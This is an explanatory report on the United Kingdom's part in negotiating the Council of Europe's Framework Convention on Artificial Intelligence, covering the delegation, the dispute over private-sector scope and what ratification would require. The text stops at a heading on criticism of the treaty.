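# The United Kingdom and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

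## What was being negotiated, and who negotiated for the UK?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States that join it commit to keeping the development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An intergovernmental body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the text between April 2022 and March 2024. The United Kingdom was a full member of the committee and signed the treaty on 5 September 2024.

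The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg, with 46 member states. Ten countries, including the UK, founded it in 1949. Its best-known work is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights enforces. The organisation drafts treaties, which bind only the states that choose to join them, and it cannot legislate for its members. It is separate from the European Union, which has 27 members and makes law that applies inside them, including the AI Act of 2024. The UK left the EU in January 2020 but remained a member of the Council of Europe.

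A framework convention sets out principles and general duties but leaves each state to decide how to meet them, whether through new legislation, existing law or administrative measures. States can add detail later through protocols, as they did with the Kyoto Protocol to the UN climate convention. The Committee had still not settled on this form in January 2023, when its papers referred to a "[Framework] Convention". Negotiators put square brackets around wording they have not agreed.

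Signing such a treaty formally signals a state's support but does not yet bind it to the duties in the text. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to be bound later, by ratifying the treaty, and the duties take effect only once the treaty is in force. In the UK, the government signs the treaty and must normally lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it.

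### From the preparatory committee to the adopted text

An Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) did the preparatory work from 2019 to 2021. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2022) lists 129 participants: the 47 member states at the time (46 since Russia's expulsion in March 2022), six observer states, 24 of the Council's own bodies, nine international organisations, 26 internet companies, and 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations. CAHAI produced a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework. In 2021 the Committee of Ministers, the member governments' decision-making body, approved the creation of the CAI to draw up the legal instrument, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

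The CAI first met in Rome on 4–6 April 2022. Its mandate referred only to an "appropriate legal instrument", which could have been weaker than a treaty. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) records that the Committee unanimously recommended a legally binding instrument, open also to interested states outside the organisation. UK officials were present, so it is fairly safe to say that the UK, as part of a unanimous committee, did not oppose a binding treaty at this stage. The Committee also asked its chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, to prepare a draft, and invited delegations to comment on it in writing before September. ECNL's *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* (2022) shows that civil society groups understood from the first day that the talks would take two years, which proved almost exactly right.

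Outsiders could follow the text through several drafts. *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*, by a French research group, describes a "zero draft" dated 6 January 2023. The Committee was working on a revised zero draft by its February session, according to Digital Watch's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, and a consolidated working draft followed in July 2023. In December 2023 the Committee decided to publish the text from its second reading. This version became the basis for the third and final reading, though it did not fix the outcome, according to Digital Watch's *9th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. The Committee finished its work at its tenth plenary, on 11–14 March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September.

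### Who was in the room

The CAI's members were the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Eleven other states took part as observers. Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others were Japan, Israel, Australia and the Holy See. Six of the eleven had places at the first meeting, and Australia first appears on the list for January 2024. The EU also took part, and European Commission officials attended. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* now lists more observer states because others joined after the treaty talks.

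The UK negotiated as a member state of the Council of Europe, which gave it a vote in the Committee. Every official participant list places it under "Member States of the Council of Europe". Some accounts wrongly group it with the observers, alongside the United States, Canada and Japan, perhaps because press reports linked the UK with several observer states in the dispute over private companies.

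Companies and civil society groups had observer places too, though many companies did not use them. At the session of 31 May to 2 June 2023, the Council of Europe recorded two people from Meta, one each from Microsoft and IBM, and nobody from Apple, Google or BT. Observers also did not see all of the bargaining. At its second plenary, in September 2022, the Committee set up a Drafting Group to prepare the convention and limited it to potential parties to the treaty, meaning states and the EU. Some observers objected. According to the Council of Europe's report of the third plenary, Schneider answered that openness and transparency were important and invited the voting members to consider whether to change the rule. They kept it, according to the decisions of that meeting (Council of Europe, 2023).

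The rule partly explains why the UK's own proposals are hard to find. The organisations most likely to report publicly on what the UK argued in the Drafting Group could not take part in it.

### The UK delegation

The best evidence of who represented the UK is the ten lists of participants that the Committee's secretariat drew up, one for each plenary in the negotiating period. Blake Bower, a senior civil servant who was then director for digital and technology policy, is the first UK name on all ten. The April 2022 list marks him as head of delegation. Later lists do not mark a UK head, but it is safe to infer that he continued to lead the delegation.

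| Plenary | UK names | Affiliations on the list |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 3 | Bower; one Office for AI official; one business department lawyer |
| September 2022 | 4 | The same three; one Foreign Office legal counsellor |
| January 2023 | 4 | Bower; two Office for AI officials; one academic |
| February 2023 | 4 | Bower; three Office for AI officials |
| April 2023 | 7 | Bower; three Office for AI officials; two government lawyers; one Foreign Office human rights adviser |
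| May–June 2023 | 8 | Bower; two Office for AI officials; three government lawyers; two Foreign Office human rights officials |
| October 2023 | 7 | Bower; two Office for AI officials; two government lawyers; two Foreign Office human rights officials |
| December 2023 | 9 | Two DSIT officials, Bower included; one from the Office for AI; one from the Foreign Office; five with only the title "lawyer" |
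| January 2024 | 19 | The December nine; ten others with no department |
| March 2024 | 14 | Two DSIT officials, Bower included; one from the Office for AI; one from the Foreign Office; ten with no department |

The Office for Artificial Intelligence was the government's AI policy unit. Two ministries ran it jointly until February 2023, when it moved into the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

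The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023) for January 2023 names Bower, two officials of the Office for AI (Rose Woolhouse, its head of international AI governance, and James Fardy, an international policy adviser) and Wayne Holmes of University College London. Holmes appears on no other list, and this one does not explain his role. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2024) for March 2024 names fourteen people, including officials from DSIT and the Foreign Office, a head of a "Human Rights team", two people titled "Head of Domestic Rights Policy Team", and a head of Council of Europe strategy.

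The lists between those two include lawyers from early on, so they do not support the impression that a small AI policy team turned into a large human rights one. A business department lawyer attended the first two meetings, and the Council of Europe (2022) also recorded a Foreign Office legal counsellor in September 2022. January and February 2023 look like the exception. In February, everyone except Bower came from the Office for AI, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023) for that session. The Council of Europe's (2023) list for the fifth plenary, in April 2023, includes the lawyers again, together with a Foreign Office human rights adviser. The Committee had already discussed versions of the zero draft in January and February, so the arrival of a text does not by itself explain the timing.

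The number of people listed for the UK stayed between seven and nine for the rest of 2023, then rose to nineteen, the highest figure, on the Council of Europe (2024) list for the ninth plenary in January 2024. The nineteen included all nine people from December. By March, seven of the nineteen were no longer listed and two new names had been added, bringing the total to fourteen.

The job titles in the participant lists may be unreliable. Steven Malby is a deputy head of the Foreign Office's human rights department in the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023) for October, a "lawyer" in the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023) for December, and "Head of Human Rights team" in March 2024. Over the same months, Alice Wyss is listed as a senior human rights adviser, then a lawyer, then a policy adviser. People probably did not change jobs that often, and the secretariat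 seems to have shortened or guessed at some entries. Fardy's October 2023 entry still describes the Office for AI as a joint unit of the culture and business departments, eight months after it stopped being one. Any count of "lawyers" or "human rights officials" in the later lists is therefore uncertain. The March 2024 list gives no department for ten of its fourteen people, although four of the ten can be placed using earlier lists. The domestic rights team was most likely in the Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for human rights law at home, but this too is a guess.

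The government assigned more people to the negotiations as the text neared completion, and they came from several parts of Whitehall, as one would expect of a state checking a draft treaty against its own law. Canada's entry also grew, from five names in April 2022 to fourteen in January 2024. Fourteen was a large delegation compared with the two names each for France and Germany in March 2024, but Türkiye had 27, and EU members could rely on the Commission's team. The lists don't show who spoke, who joined only by video link when sessions were hybrid, or what instructions anyone had. A delegation with many human rights officials might have been pressing for stronger protections or looking for ways to narrow them.

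At the first meeting, the Committee also elected Bower to a two-year term on its Bureau, the small group that helps the chair plan and steer the work. He was one of seven ordinary members, alongside the chair and vice-chair. The seat gave him an early view of the agenda and regular contact with Schneider, but it gave the UK no extra vote. Amit Thapar, who had been head of AI strategy at the Office for AI, sat on a later Bureau, after the treaty was complete.

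The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, also did research for the Council of Europe on how to assess an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its researchers made a proposal during the CAHAI period that contributed to HUDERIA, the assessment method that became the CAI's main task once the convention was finished. HUDERIA is non-binding guidance. The Institute was advising the Council of Europe, not representing the UK government, and no UK entry on the ten lists gives it as an affiliation, so its work is not evidence of what the government wanted in the treaty.

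### The policy the delegation brought from London

While these officials were negotiating, their government decided not to legislate on AI for the time being. DSIT's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed that existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and Ofcom for communications, apply five principles within their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It proposed no AI act or AI regulator, and the principles would have no statutory force at first. If experience showed a need, ministers expected to add a legal duty on regulators to have regard to them.

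In February 2024, the government restated its policy of no new AI statute in its response to the consultation on the white paper. It asked leading regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. It accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once understanding of the risks had matured, but thought it was too early to do so. The UK delegation took this policy into the last negotiating plenary about five weeks later.

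The two documents contain little about the Strasbourg talks. The government named the CAI in the white paper as one of the international bodies in which it was active, but it did not set out in either document what it wanted the convention to contain.

The domestic policy did not have to conflict with a binding treaty. A framework convention lets each state choose how to meet its obligations, and much of the law that UK regulators already enforce, such as data protection and equality law, is statute. Still, the government had just ruled out early legislation, so it had an obvious reason to be wary of any clause that might force it to legislate, especially for private companies. This motive is an inference from published policy, not a record of what the delegation argued.

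## What position did the UK take on private companies and other questions of scope?

The hardest dispute in the negotiations was about private companies. The treaty would place duties on states, not directly on businesses, but negotiators disagreed about whether a state would have to ensure that companies' AI systems respect human rights, or only the systems its own public bodies use. Journalists and researchers report that the UK backed the United States, which wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a state chose to go further. They are probably right, but the evidence is mostly second-hand, and no UK government statement of that position from the negotiating period has come to light.

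### From covering companies to letting each state choose

The first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the chair proposed on 30 June 2022, would have required states to apply the convention "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It gave public bodies some extra duties, such as checking beforehand that a system was necessary and proportionate. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), of 6 January 2023, still covered companies. It also listed employment, housing and finance among the areas where states would have to ensure that public and private uses of AI complied with human rights law.

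The US objected from the start, according to Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet that followed the talks closely. In June 2023 it reported that the US had just proposed an opt-in. The treaty would apply to AI systems used by a state or on its behalf, and each state could declare, at signature, at ratification or later, how far it would extend the treaty to anyone else. More often, a treaty's duties apply unless a state enters a reservation against them. An opt-in would have spared a government the embarrassment of publicly exempting its own companies from a human rights treaty.

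The chair did not adopt the American wording. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), issued that July, did not distinguish between public and private users. But its scope article carried an asterisk, which meant that the Committee had not yet discussed the wording.

By the end of the year the disagreement was visible in the text itself. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), of 18 December, contained three versions of the scope article, with no state's name against any of them:

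- Option A applied the treaty to every AI activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever carried it out.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and those acting for them. For private entities, states would "take appropriate steps" towards the treaty's aims.
- Option C applied it to everyone in principle, but states would have to ensure compliance only by public bodies. They would address the risks from private entities "progressively".

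None of these options was purely opt-in, because even Option B gave states some duty concerning companies. The choice in early 2024 was therefore less stark than most press accounts suggest.

The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, opposed the American exemption because it was concerned about human rights in the private sector, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*. It instead offered an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies by default but a state could exempt them from some duties. The exemptions would have had time limits, according to the National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty*. The plenary of 23–26 January 2024 ended without agreement, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, which draws on Euractiv's reporting.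 The secretariat's account, the Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024), lists coverage of "both public and private actors" among the matters delegations raised, but does not record who argued for what.

The Committee finished the treaty in March, the deadline if ministers were to adopt it in May. *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024), by Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that observed the talks, describes the compromise. The treaty covers both the public and private sectors, but each state chooses whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures". The state declares its choice when it joins and can change it later.

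Commentators disagree on whether the treaty's arrangement for private companies is an opt-in or an opt-out. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, which draws on interviews about the negotiations, concludes that the opt-in prevailed. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, calls it an opt-out. The arrangement is a hybrid. A state may decline to apply the treaty's duties to companies, as the US wanted, but it must still do something about the risks they create. It must also make its choice public, a condition that Hoxtell credits to the Commission.

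Suppose a British supermarket chain ranks job applicants with software that marks them down for career breaks, which affects more women than men. Different versions of the treaty would have required quite different things of the UK in this case.

| Version | What the UK would have had to do about the supermarket's software |
|---|---|
| Zero draft and its revision, 2022–23 | Ensure that its use respected human rights |
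| US opt-in, 2023 | Nothing, unless the UK had declared that it would extend the treaty to companies |
| Option A, December 2023 | Apply the treaty in full |
| Option B, December 2023 | Take "appropriate steps" |
| Option C, December 2023 | Address the risks progressively |
| Commission's opt-out, January 2024 | Apply the treaty, unless the UK had exempted companies from the duty in question |
| March 2024 bargain | Apply the treaty's duties to the supermarket or address the risks by other measures, and declare which |

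If a ministry had used the same software, or had hired a recruitment firm to run it, the treaty would have applied under every version. Under the opt-in, the supermarket's rejected applicant could still have relied on UK equality and data protection law, which already binds private employers, but the treaty would have given her no further protection.

### How good is the evidence on the UK?

In its early written comments on the treaty, the UK did not ask for it to cover the private sector, unlike several other delegations. The comments fill about seven pages of the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a restricted document of 8 September 2022 with submissions from seven member states. The civil liberties group Statewatch published a leaked copy. According to Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial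 Intelligence*, the UK offered "initial official-level views", written while the country was between administrations. Statewatch also says the UK emphasised innovation and sparing companies unnecessary burdens.

Statewatch took the omission as a sign that the UK agreed with the US. This inference is weak because the zero draft already covered private companies, and a government content with that could have chosen not to comment. Statewatch wrongly believed that the draft applied only to public bodies, in which case a state that wanted companies covered would have needed to ask. Japan was much clearer, calling the scope "unclear and too broad" in its comments in the Council of Europe compilation.

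The claim that the UK actively supported the US appears in an early 2023 note by the law firm Burges Salmon, which gave no source. The firm wrote that the US had argued for a treaty limited to public bodies at the Committee's "last official meeting", with support from Canada, Japan, the UK and Israel. It also wrote that the Commission was still waiting for a negotiating mandate, which the Commission had received in November 2022, so the firm was probably relying on press coverage of the September 2022 plenary. The most likely source is Euractiv, which was reporting on the Commission's delay that autumn, but this is a guess.

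The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation with observer status, wrote its own reports of the early plenaries. In *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the ICC noted that the draft covered the private sector and promised its members to watch that point in particular. Neither that report nor its January 2023 report mentions any UK intervention on companies. Both reports are short, so the omission is only weak evidence against Burges Salmon's account, but they don't confirm it either.

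Later evidence is better. In June 2023 Euractiv, which had seen the text of the US proposal, named the UK, Canada and Israel as supporters of the American push, but it did not say how it knew who the supporters were. In March 2024 Politico reported that the UK backed exempting companies, according to GIXtools' *US pushes to weaken international human rights treaty*, which correctly describes the UK as a member state. Lamont's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* (2024) also places the UK among the states that wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies. Hoxtell is the most useful source here because the study cites interviews as well as the press for its statement that Canada, Japan and the UK backed the opt-in.

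Japan and Israel are each missing from some of these lists, but the UK and Canada are on all of them. So the UK very likely favoured the American model. How it showed this is unknown. It may have spoken in the Drafting Group, helped to write the proposal, or just told the Americans that it supported them.

*International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin, makes the much stronger claim that the UK threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. It attributes the threat collectively to the US and "allies like Canada, Israel, Japan and the U.K.", and gives no source. The summary also has some visible errors, since it is dated 10 January but describes the meeting of 23–26 January, and it treats the UK as an observer.

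Other accounts attribute a threat, or something close to one, only to the US. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators insisted that the opt-in was the only way Washington could sign. Hoxtell says of the UK only that an opt-out might have deterred "key players like the US or the UK", citing 2024 reporting by Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* says the UK supported the American position, but mentions only the US, Canada and Japan as states whose failure to sign would weaken the treaty. Akin may well have turned a worry about who would join into a threat by every country on the American side. The claim about the UK needs a better source before it can be treated as fact.

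The closest thing to an official UK view is an answer that the science minister, Lord Vallance, gave in the House of Lords in October 2024, after the UK had signed the convention. He said that it applied to the public sector, including its use of private firms, and that there was also "an obligation to consider how private sector activities can be taken into account", according to Parallel Parliament's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His answer is evidence of how ministers later understood the convention, but not of what the UK had asked for in the talks, because he was describing the finished text and belonged to a Labour government that took office after the talks had ended.

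The ICC, an observer, recorded the UK's position on one question of procedure. Its *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that Canada and the UK spoke in support when the US proposed the closed Drafting Group in September 2022. It adds that the Committee never formally approved the motion, although the minutes presented it as approved. When the plenary returned to the matter in January 2023, Slovenia and Austria showed some sympathy for the excluded groups. The UK and the EU then suggested upholding the decision, and the other states agreed.

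The Council of Europe's *3rd Bureau Meeting* (2023) reports that the Committee's Bureau, which included Blake Bower of the UK delegation, had already recommended the closed group on 5 January. It does not record what individual members said. Hoxtell found that officials later defended the group as faster and more candid, since states' positions had been leaking. Euractiv's sources, quoted by Statewatch, said the US had asked for the change to keep countries' positions from becoming public.

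### The arguments, and the UK's likely reasons

The main argument for flexibility was that more states would join. Lamont notes that human rights treaties with more rigid provisions tend to be ratified by fewer states. Without the US, the treaty would not have covered the country where most of the largest AI companies are based. Like the UK, several EU members wanted a text that the US could accept. Germany, France, Spain, Czechia, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania put wide membership ahead of an ambitious text, according to the National Law Review. But they were giving up less than the UK, which had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. As Hoxtell notes, that act was going to bind their companies whatever the treaty required.

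Supporters of flexibility also wanted states to choose their own methods. In the Council of Europe compilation, Switzerland asked for a convention that took account of the different responsibilities of public and private actors. SIIA, an American trade association, warned in its *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (January 2024) that binding requirements might conflict with the voluntary commitments AI companies had just made to the White House, including outside testing of new systems and labels on AI-generated content.

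The case for covering private companies is that AI can do a person the same harm whoever uses it. An applicant rejected by biased software loses the job whether the employer is a ministry or a supermarket. In its 2022 comments, the Council of Europe's own anti-racism commission regretted that the stricter rules in the zero draft applied only to the public sector, and wrote that discrimination by private bodies is "no less frequent nor damaging". The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) later argued that private entities develop and deploy many AI systems, and that treating them differently "creates a significant loophole". The open letter *ARTICLE 19's EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve outs* called on the negotiators to cover both sectors equally.

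The membership argument has held up fairly well as far as signatures go. The US, the UK and Israel signed on the first day, and Hoxtell records that Canada and Japan followed by September 2025. It is impossible to know whether these states would have signed a stricter text. In March 2024, however, Lamont doubted that the US Senate would ratify any major new human rights treaty. If that doubt was right, the other states had weakened the text for a signature that might never bind the US.

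The UK's reasons are not on record. The obvious explanation, inferred from its domestic policy, is that ministers did not want a treaty to force them to legislate for companies. Hoxtell comes closest to saying this, writing that the US and the UK promote a "light" approach to regulation, but that remark is about global AI policy, not the UK's conduct in Strasbourg.

The explanation also has weaknesses. Hoxtell's interviewees connect the American position with American law, because the Biden administration was working within existing executive powers and did not want to get ahead of Congress. UK ministers did not face that constraint, since a government with a Commons majority can normally pass a law on companies. The timing is also slightly awkward. If Burges Salmon is right, the UK was already supporting the US before it published its white paper in March 2023, although the thinking behind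 the paper was no doubt older.

More importantly, the policy better explains why the UK would want to choose its own methods than why it would want to leave companies out. Under Option B or C in the December draft, the UK could probably have cited its regulators and existing statutes as its "steps" on private companies. Wanting to keep the US in the treaty would explain the UK's reported position equally well, and the evidence does not distinguish between the two motives.

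### National security, defence and research

US officials wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, according to Hoxtell. They reasoned that states with poor human rights records, such as China, would then have to accept limits on those uses to join. The Commission had no mandate from the EU's member states to include national security, and the US eventually gave way to "the EU and other states". Hoxtell does not say whether the UK was one of them. The UK's support for the US in the dispute over companies does not indicate its view on national security, because the US and EU positions were the opposite of what that dispute might suggest.

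The drafts changed several times on defence and national security. The Council of Europe's zero draft excluded only AI used for national defence, which the organisation's statute places outside its remit. Japan asked how national defence differed from national security, and doubted that anyone could separate military from civilian purposes while a system was still in development. The July 2023 draft dropped the defence exclusion from the scope article but allowed states to restrict the treaty's principles for security and defence reasons where their existing law permitted it.

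The Council of Europe's December draft then offered four versions of a national security clause. Under the first two, states would not have had to apply the treaty to AI that protects "essential national security interests", as long as they respected international law; one of these also required respect for democratic institutions. The third protected any measures a state "determines are necessary", which would have left much of the judgement to the state. The fourth allowed states to restrict particular provisions. A separate proposal excluded national defence. The UK may well have wanted a broad exemption because of its large intelligence agencies, but no source documents a UK position on any of these texts.

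The treatment of research changed in a similar way. The zero draft applied some principles to research as well as design and use. From July 2023 the drafts exempted research and development unless developers tested or used a system in ways that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In December, Option C went further and protected any research that complied with a state's own law, while a bracketed alternative under Option B would have put research back in scope. Civil society groups wanted duties from the earliest stages of development. Hoxtell found that government officials broadly resisted detailed rules on research because they feared the rules would harm innovation. Statewatch's description of the UK's September 2022 comments suggests that UK officials shared this concern, but nobody reports what they said about the research exemption.

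## What would the adopted treaty require of the UK?

If the UK ratifies the Framework Convention, it will have to apply the treaty in full to the AI that its public bodies use, and address the risks from the AI that private companies use. The treaty leaves most of the methods to the government, and no international court will enforce it.

The treaty has 36 articles (Council of Europe, 2024), and an explanatory report comments on them one by one (Council of Europe, 2024). The report is not an authoritative interpretation. But states negotiated it together with the treaty, and lawyers can use it where the treaty's text is unclear (Stoyanova, 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

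### Who and what the treaty covers

Under Article 3, a state must apply the treaty to the AI activities of "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". These activities run from a system's design to its retirement. According to the explanatory report, a public authority is any public-law body at any level, so in the UK the term would include government departments, police forces and local councils. The same rule covers companies working under contract to these bodies, and a state cannot opt out of it.

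For all other companies, Article 3 contains the compromise of March 2024. A state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and declare whether it will do so by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain the main duties, or by "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, the state must adopt or keep some measure against the risks rather than just acknowledge them, but the measure can be administrative or even voluntary, and no new law is required. An industry code of practice might therefore be enough. Nothing in Article 3 prevents a state from later moving from the stricter option to the looser one.

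The treaty does not cover national defence. A state also need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security interests, provided they comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. MI5 could therefore disregard the treaty's documentation rules, for example, but the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply to its work. Unlike two of the December 2023 options, the adopted text does not limit the exemption to "essential" interests. It also does not define national security, so the UK would be the first to judge what the term covers.

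The treaty exempts research until a system is available for use, with much the same exception for risky testing as in the July 2023 draft. It would not apply to a university training a face-matching model on artificial images, but it would apply to a trial of the same model on shoppers in a high street. Once a system is available, its earlier design and development should in principle comply too, according to the explanatory report.

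### The duties in Chapters II to VI

Under most of the duties, each state "shall adopt or maintain" measures. The word "maintain" lets the UK count the laws and regulators it already has towards meeting these duties.

| Chapter | What the UK would have to do | What it could decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| II. General obligations | Keep AI activities consistent with its human rights obligations; seek to protect democratic institutions, the courts and public debate | The means, provided that the result respects human rights |
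| III. Principles | Give effect to dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation | How each principle fits into domestic law |
| IV. Remedies and safeguards | Ensure that people can get enough information to contest decisions, can complain to an authority and have procedural safeguards | Which effects on human rights are "significant"; when a system has "substantially informed" a decision |
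| V. Risk and impact management | Provide for assessment, prevention, monitoring and documentation of risks throughout a system's life, with testing where appropriate | Who assesses the risks and how; whether any use needs a ban |
| VI. Implementation | Carry out the treaty without discrimination; take account of children and disabled people; promote consultation and digital skills | The topics, form and frequency of consultation |

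The treaty's obligations vary in strength. Where an AI system significantly affects human rights, the state "shall ensure" effective procedural safeguards, and the explanatory report gives human review of decisions as an example. The state need only "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine. A chatbot on a government website would probably have to identify itself. Article 13 has the weakest wording, as each state "is called upon" to enable controlled environments for testing new systems.

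The treaty's clause on bans only requires a state to assess the need for a ban, a moratorium or some other measure for uses of AI that the state considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The government decides which uses those are, and could conclude that there are none.

The treaty creates no new human rights, as Lord Vallance told peers in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament. But it does create new duties, and the explanatory report refers to "specific new obligations" on remedies. The drafters accepted guidance, circulars and court rulings, as well as legislation, as ways to implement the treaty, so Hoxtell goes too far in writing that ratifying states will have to transpose it into law.

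Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has been asking how much difference the convention will make, and how far UK law already protects human rights where AI is concerned. The difference will depend largely on existing law, because ratification would change little where UK law already does what a chapter requires.

### Oversight and reporting

Each state must set up or designate at least one independent and impartial mechanism to oversee compliance, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The UK could name existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, and the explanatory report also allows for oversight units inside government bodies if they have enough distance from those they oversee. This could still be one of the harder duties for the UK to meet, because it has no AI regulator and the treaty's duties span the remits of all its existing regulators.

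A state must also report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, to the Conference of the Parties, which is made up of representatives of the states that have joined. The report must cover companies as well as public bodies, so a government that chose "other measures" would have to account for them. The Conference has no fixed timetable and can make only non-binding recommendations. States must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

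The treaty does not create a court. Someone who lost a benefit because of faulty software could not take the UK to an international court for breaching the treaty. They could rely on it directly in a British court only if Parliament had written it into domestic law.

The treaty might still help her indirectly. Stoyanova notes that the European Court of Human Rights uses other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, which does bind the UK. The Court decided a facial recognition case against Russia in 2023, but by 2025 it had not ruled on harm from an AI system, so the treaty's principles could have some influence on its early judgments.

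### Facial recognition software for the police

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, raised this case during the exchange of 15 October 2024. He asked how the convention would affect private firms that supply the Home Office and police forces with facial recognition software, which he called "much flawed". He believed that states could choose how to apply the treaty's principles to private actors, "including those operating at the state's behest". He was wrong about that last group, because states have this choice only for companies that are not acting for a public body. Lord Vallance correctly replied that the treaty covers the public sector's use of private firms, but he did not say what would change for the police or their suppliers.

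Suppose a police force hires a company to run live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The force is a public authority and the company is acting on its behalf, so Chapters II to VI apply to both. The UK would need measures to ensure that someone assessed the risks, including whether the software misidentifies some groups more often than others, and kept checking during use. A man stopped because of a false match should be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the decision. The treaty would probably not entitle him to a warning about the cameras, because the drafters did not intend the duty to notify people to cover police operations that a notice would defeat.

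How the treaty applies is less clear if the company developed the software for the general market and merely sold the police a licence. The explanatory report mentions procurement, which suggests that the treaty covers the purchase, but the company was hardly acting for the police when it trained the system years earlier. Stoyanova identifies "acting on behalf" as a phrase that states may dispute. In practice, the force would probably have to obtain the supplier's test results by contract, because it could not assess the risks properly without them.

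Part of the operation could also fall outside the treaty on national security grounds. The treaty covers ordinary police work, but it might not cover a search for terrorism suspects, even if the same camera is also being used to find shoplifters.

The treaty would not stop the UK from expanding police use of facial recognition if the government managed the risks, although Wagner (2024), in *AI Facial Recognition Surveillance in the UK*, contrasted the UK's signature with the prime minister's plans for wider deployment. According to Westminster Brief's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), a minister told the Lords in December 2025 that the police already had a legal basis for using the technology and that the government intended to write clearer, more specific rules. A questioner objected that the police's algorithm had been biased by race and against women.

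By July 2026 ministers were still working out the new framework and had put £11 million into 40 new live facial recognition units, according to Westminster Brief's *Counterterrorism*. The framework could count among the UK's measures under the treaty if it deals with risks such as bias.

### A private employer's hiring software

A supermarket chain whose software marks down job applicants for career breaks is not acting for a public body, so the treaty would only require the UK to address the risk to human rights. The UK could hardly deny that risk, because the explanatory report lists recruitment among the uses of AI that might lead to human rights violations. If the UK chose "other measures", it could point to equality and data protection law, perhaps with guidance for employers.

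If the UK applied Chapters II to VI to companies instead, a rejected applicant should have a better chance of seeing how the system reached its result and contesting it, but she might never learn that software had ranked her. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a question to ministers in the Lords, Lord Holmes described a jobseeker who keeps missing the shortlist, "not even knowing that AI is in the mix". The duty to notify people covers those who interact with an AI system, and uploading a CV may not count as interaction. The people affected must be given other information about a system only "where appropriate and applicable". These protections also depend on the UK accepting that the software could "significantly" affect human rights.

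Three signatories have declared which option they will take, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway declared at signature, in September 2024, that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. The EU made the same commitment when it ratified in May 2026, but said it would meet that commitment through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" in May 2025 but did not name any.

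The database listed no declaration by the UK in October 2026. The UK is not in breach, since it can wait until it ratifies to make one. Eighteen of the 21 signatories had made no declaration, including the US, Canada and Japan.

Stoyanova finds it hard to draw a clear line between the two options, and the EU's declaration shows why. The EU is applying the treaty to companies through a law it already had. The UK could try something similar with its equality and data protection statutes, but it would then have to show that they cover everything in Chapters II to VI, including risk assessment and documentation. Under "other measures", it would only have to show that it was addressing the risks. Given its reported position in the talks, the UK seems more likely to choose "other measures", but this is a guess.

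### Criticism of the text

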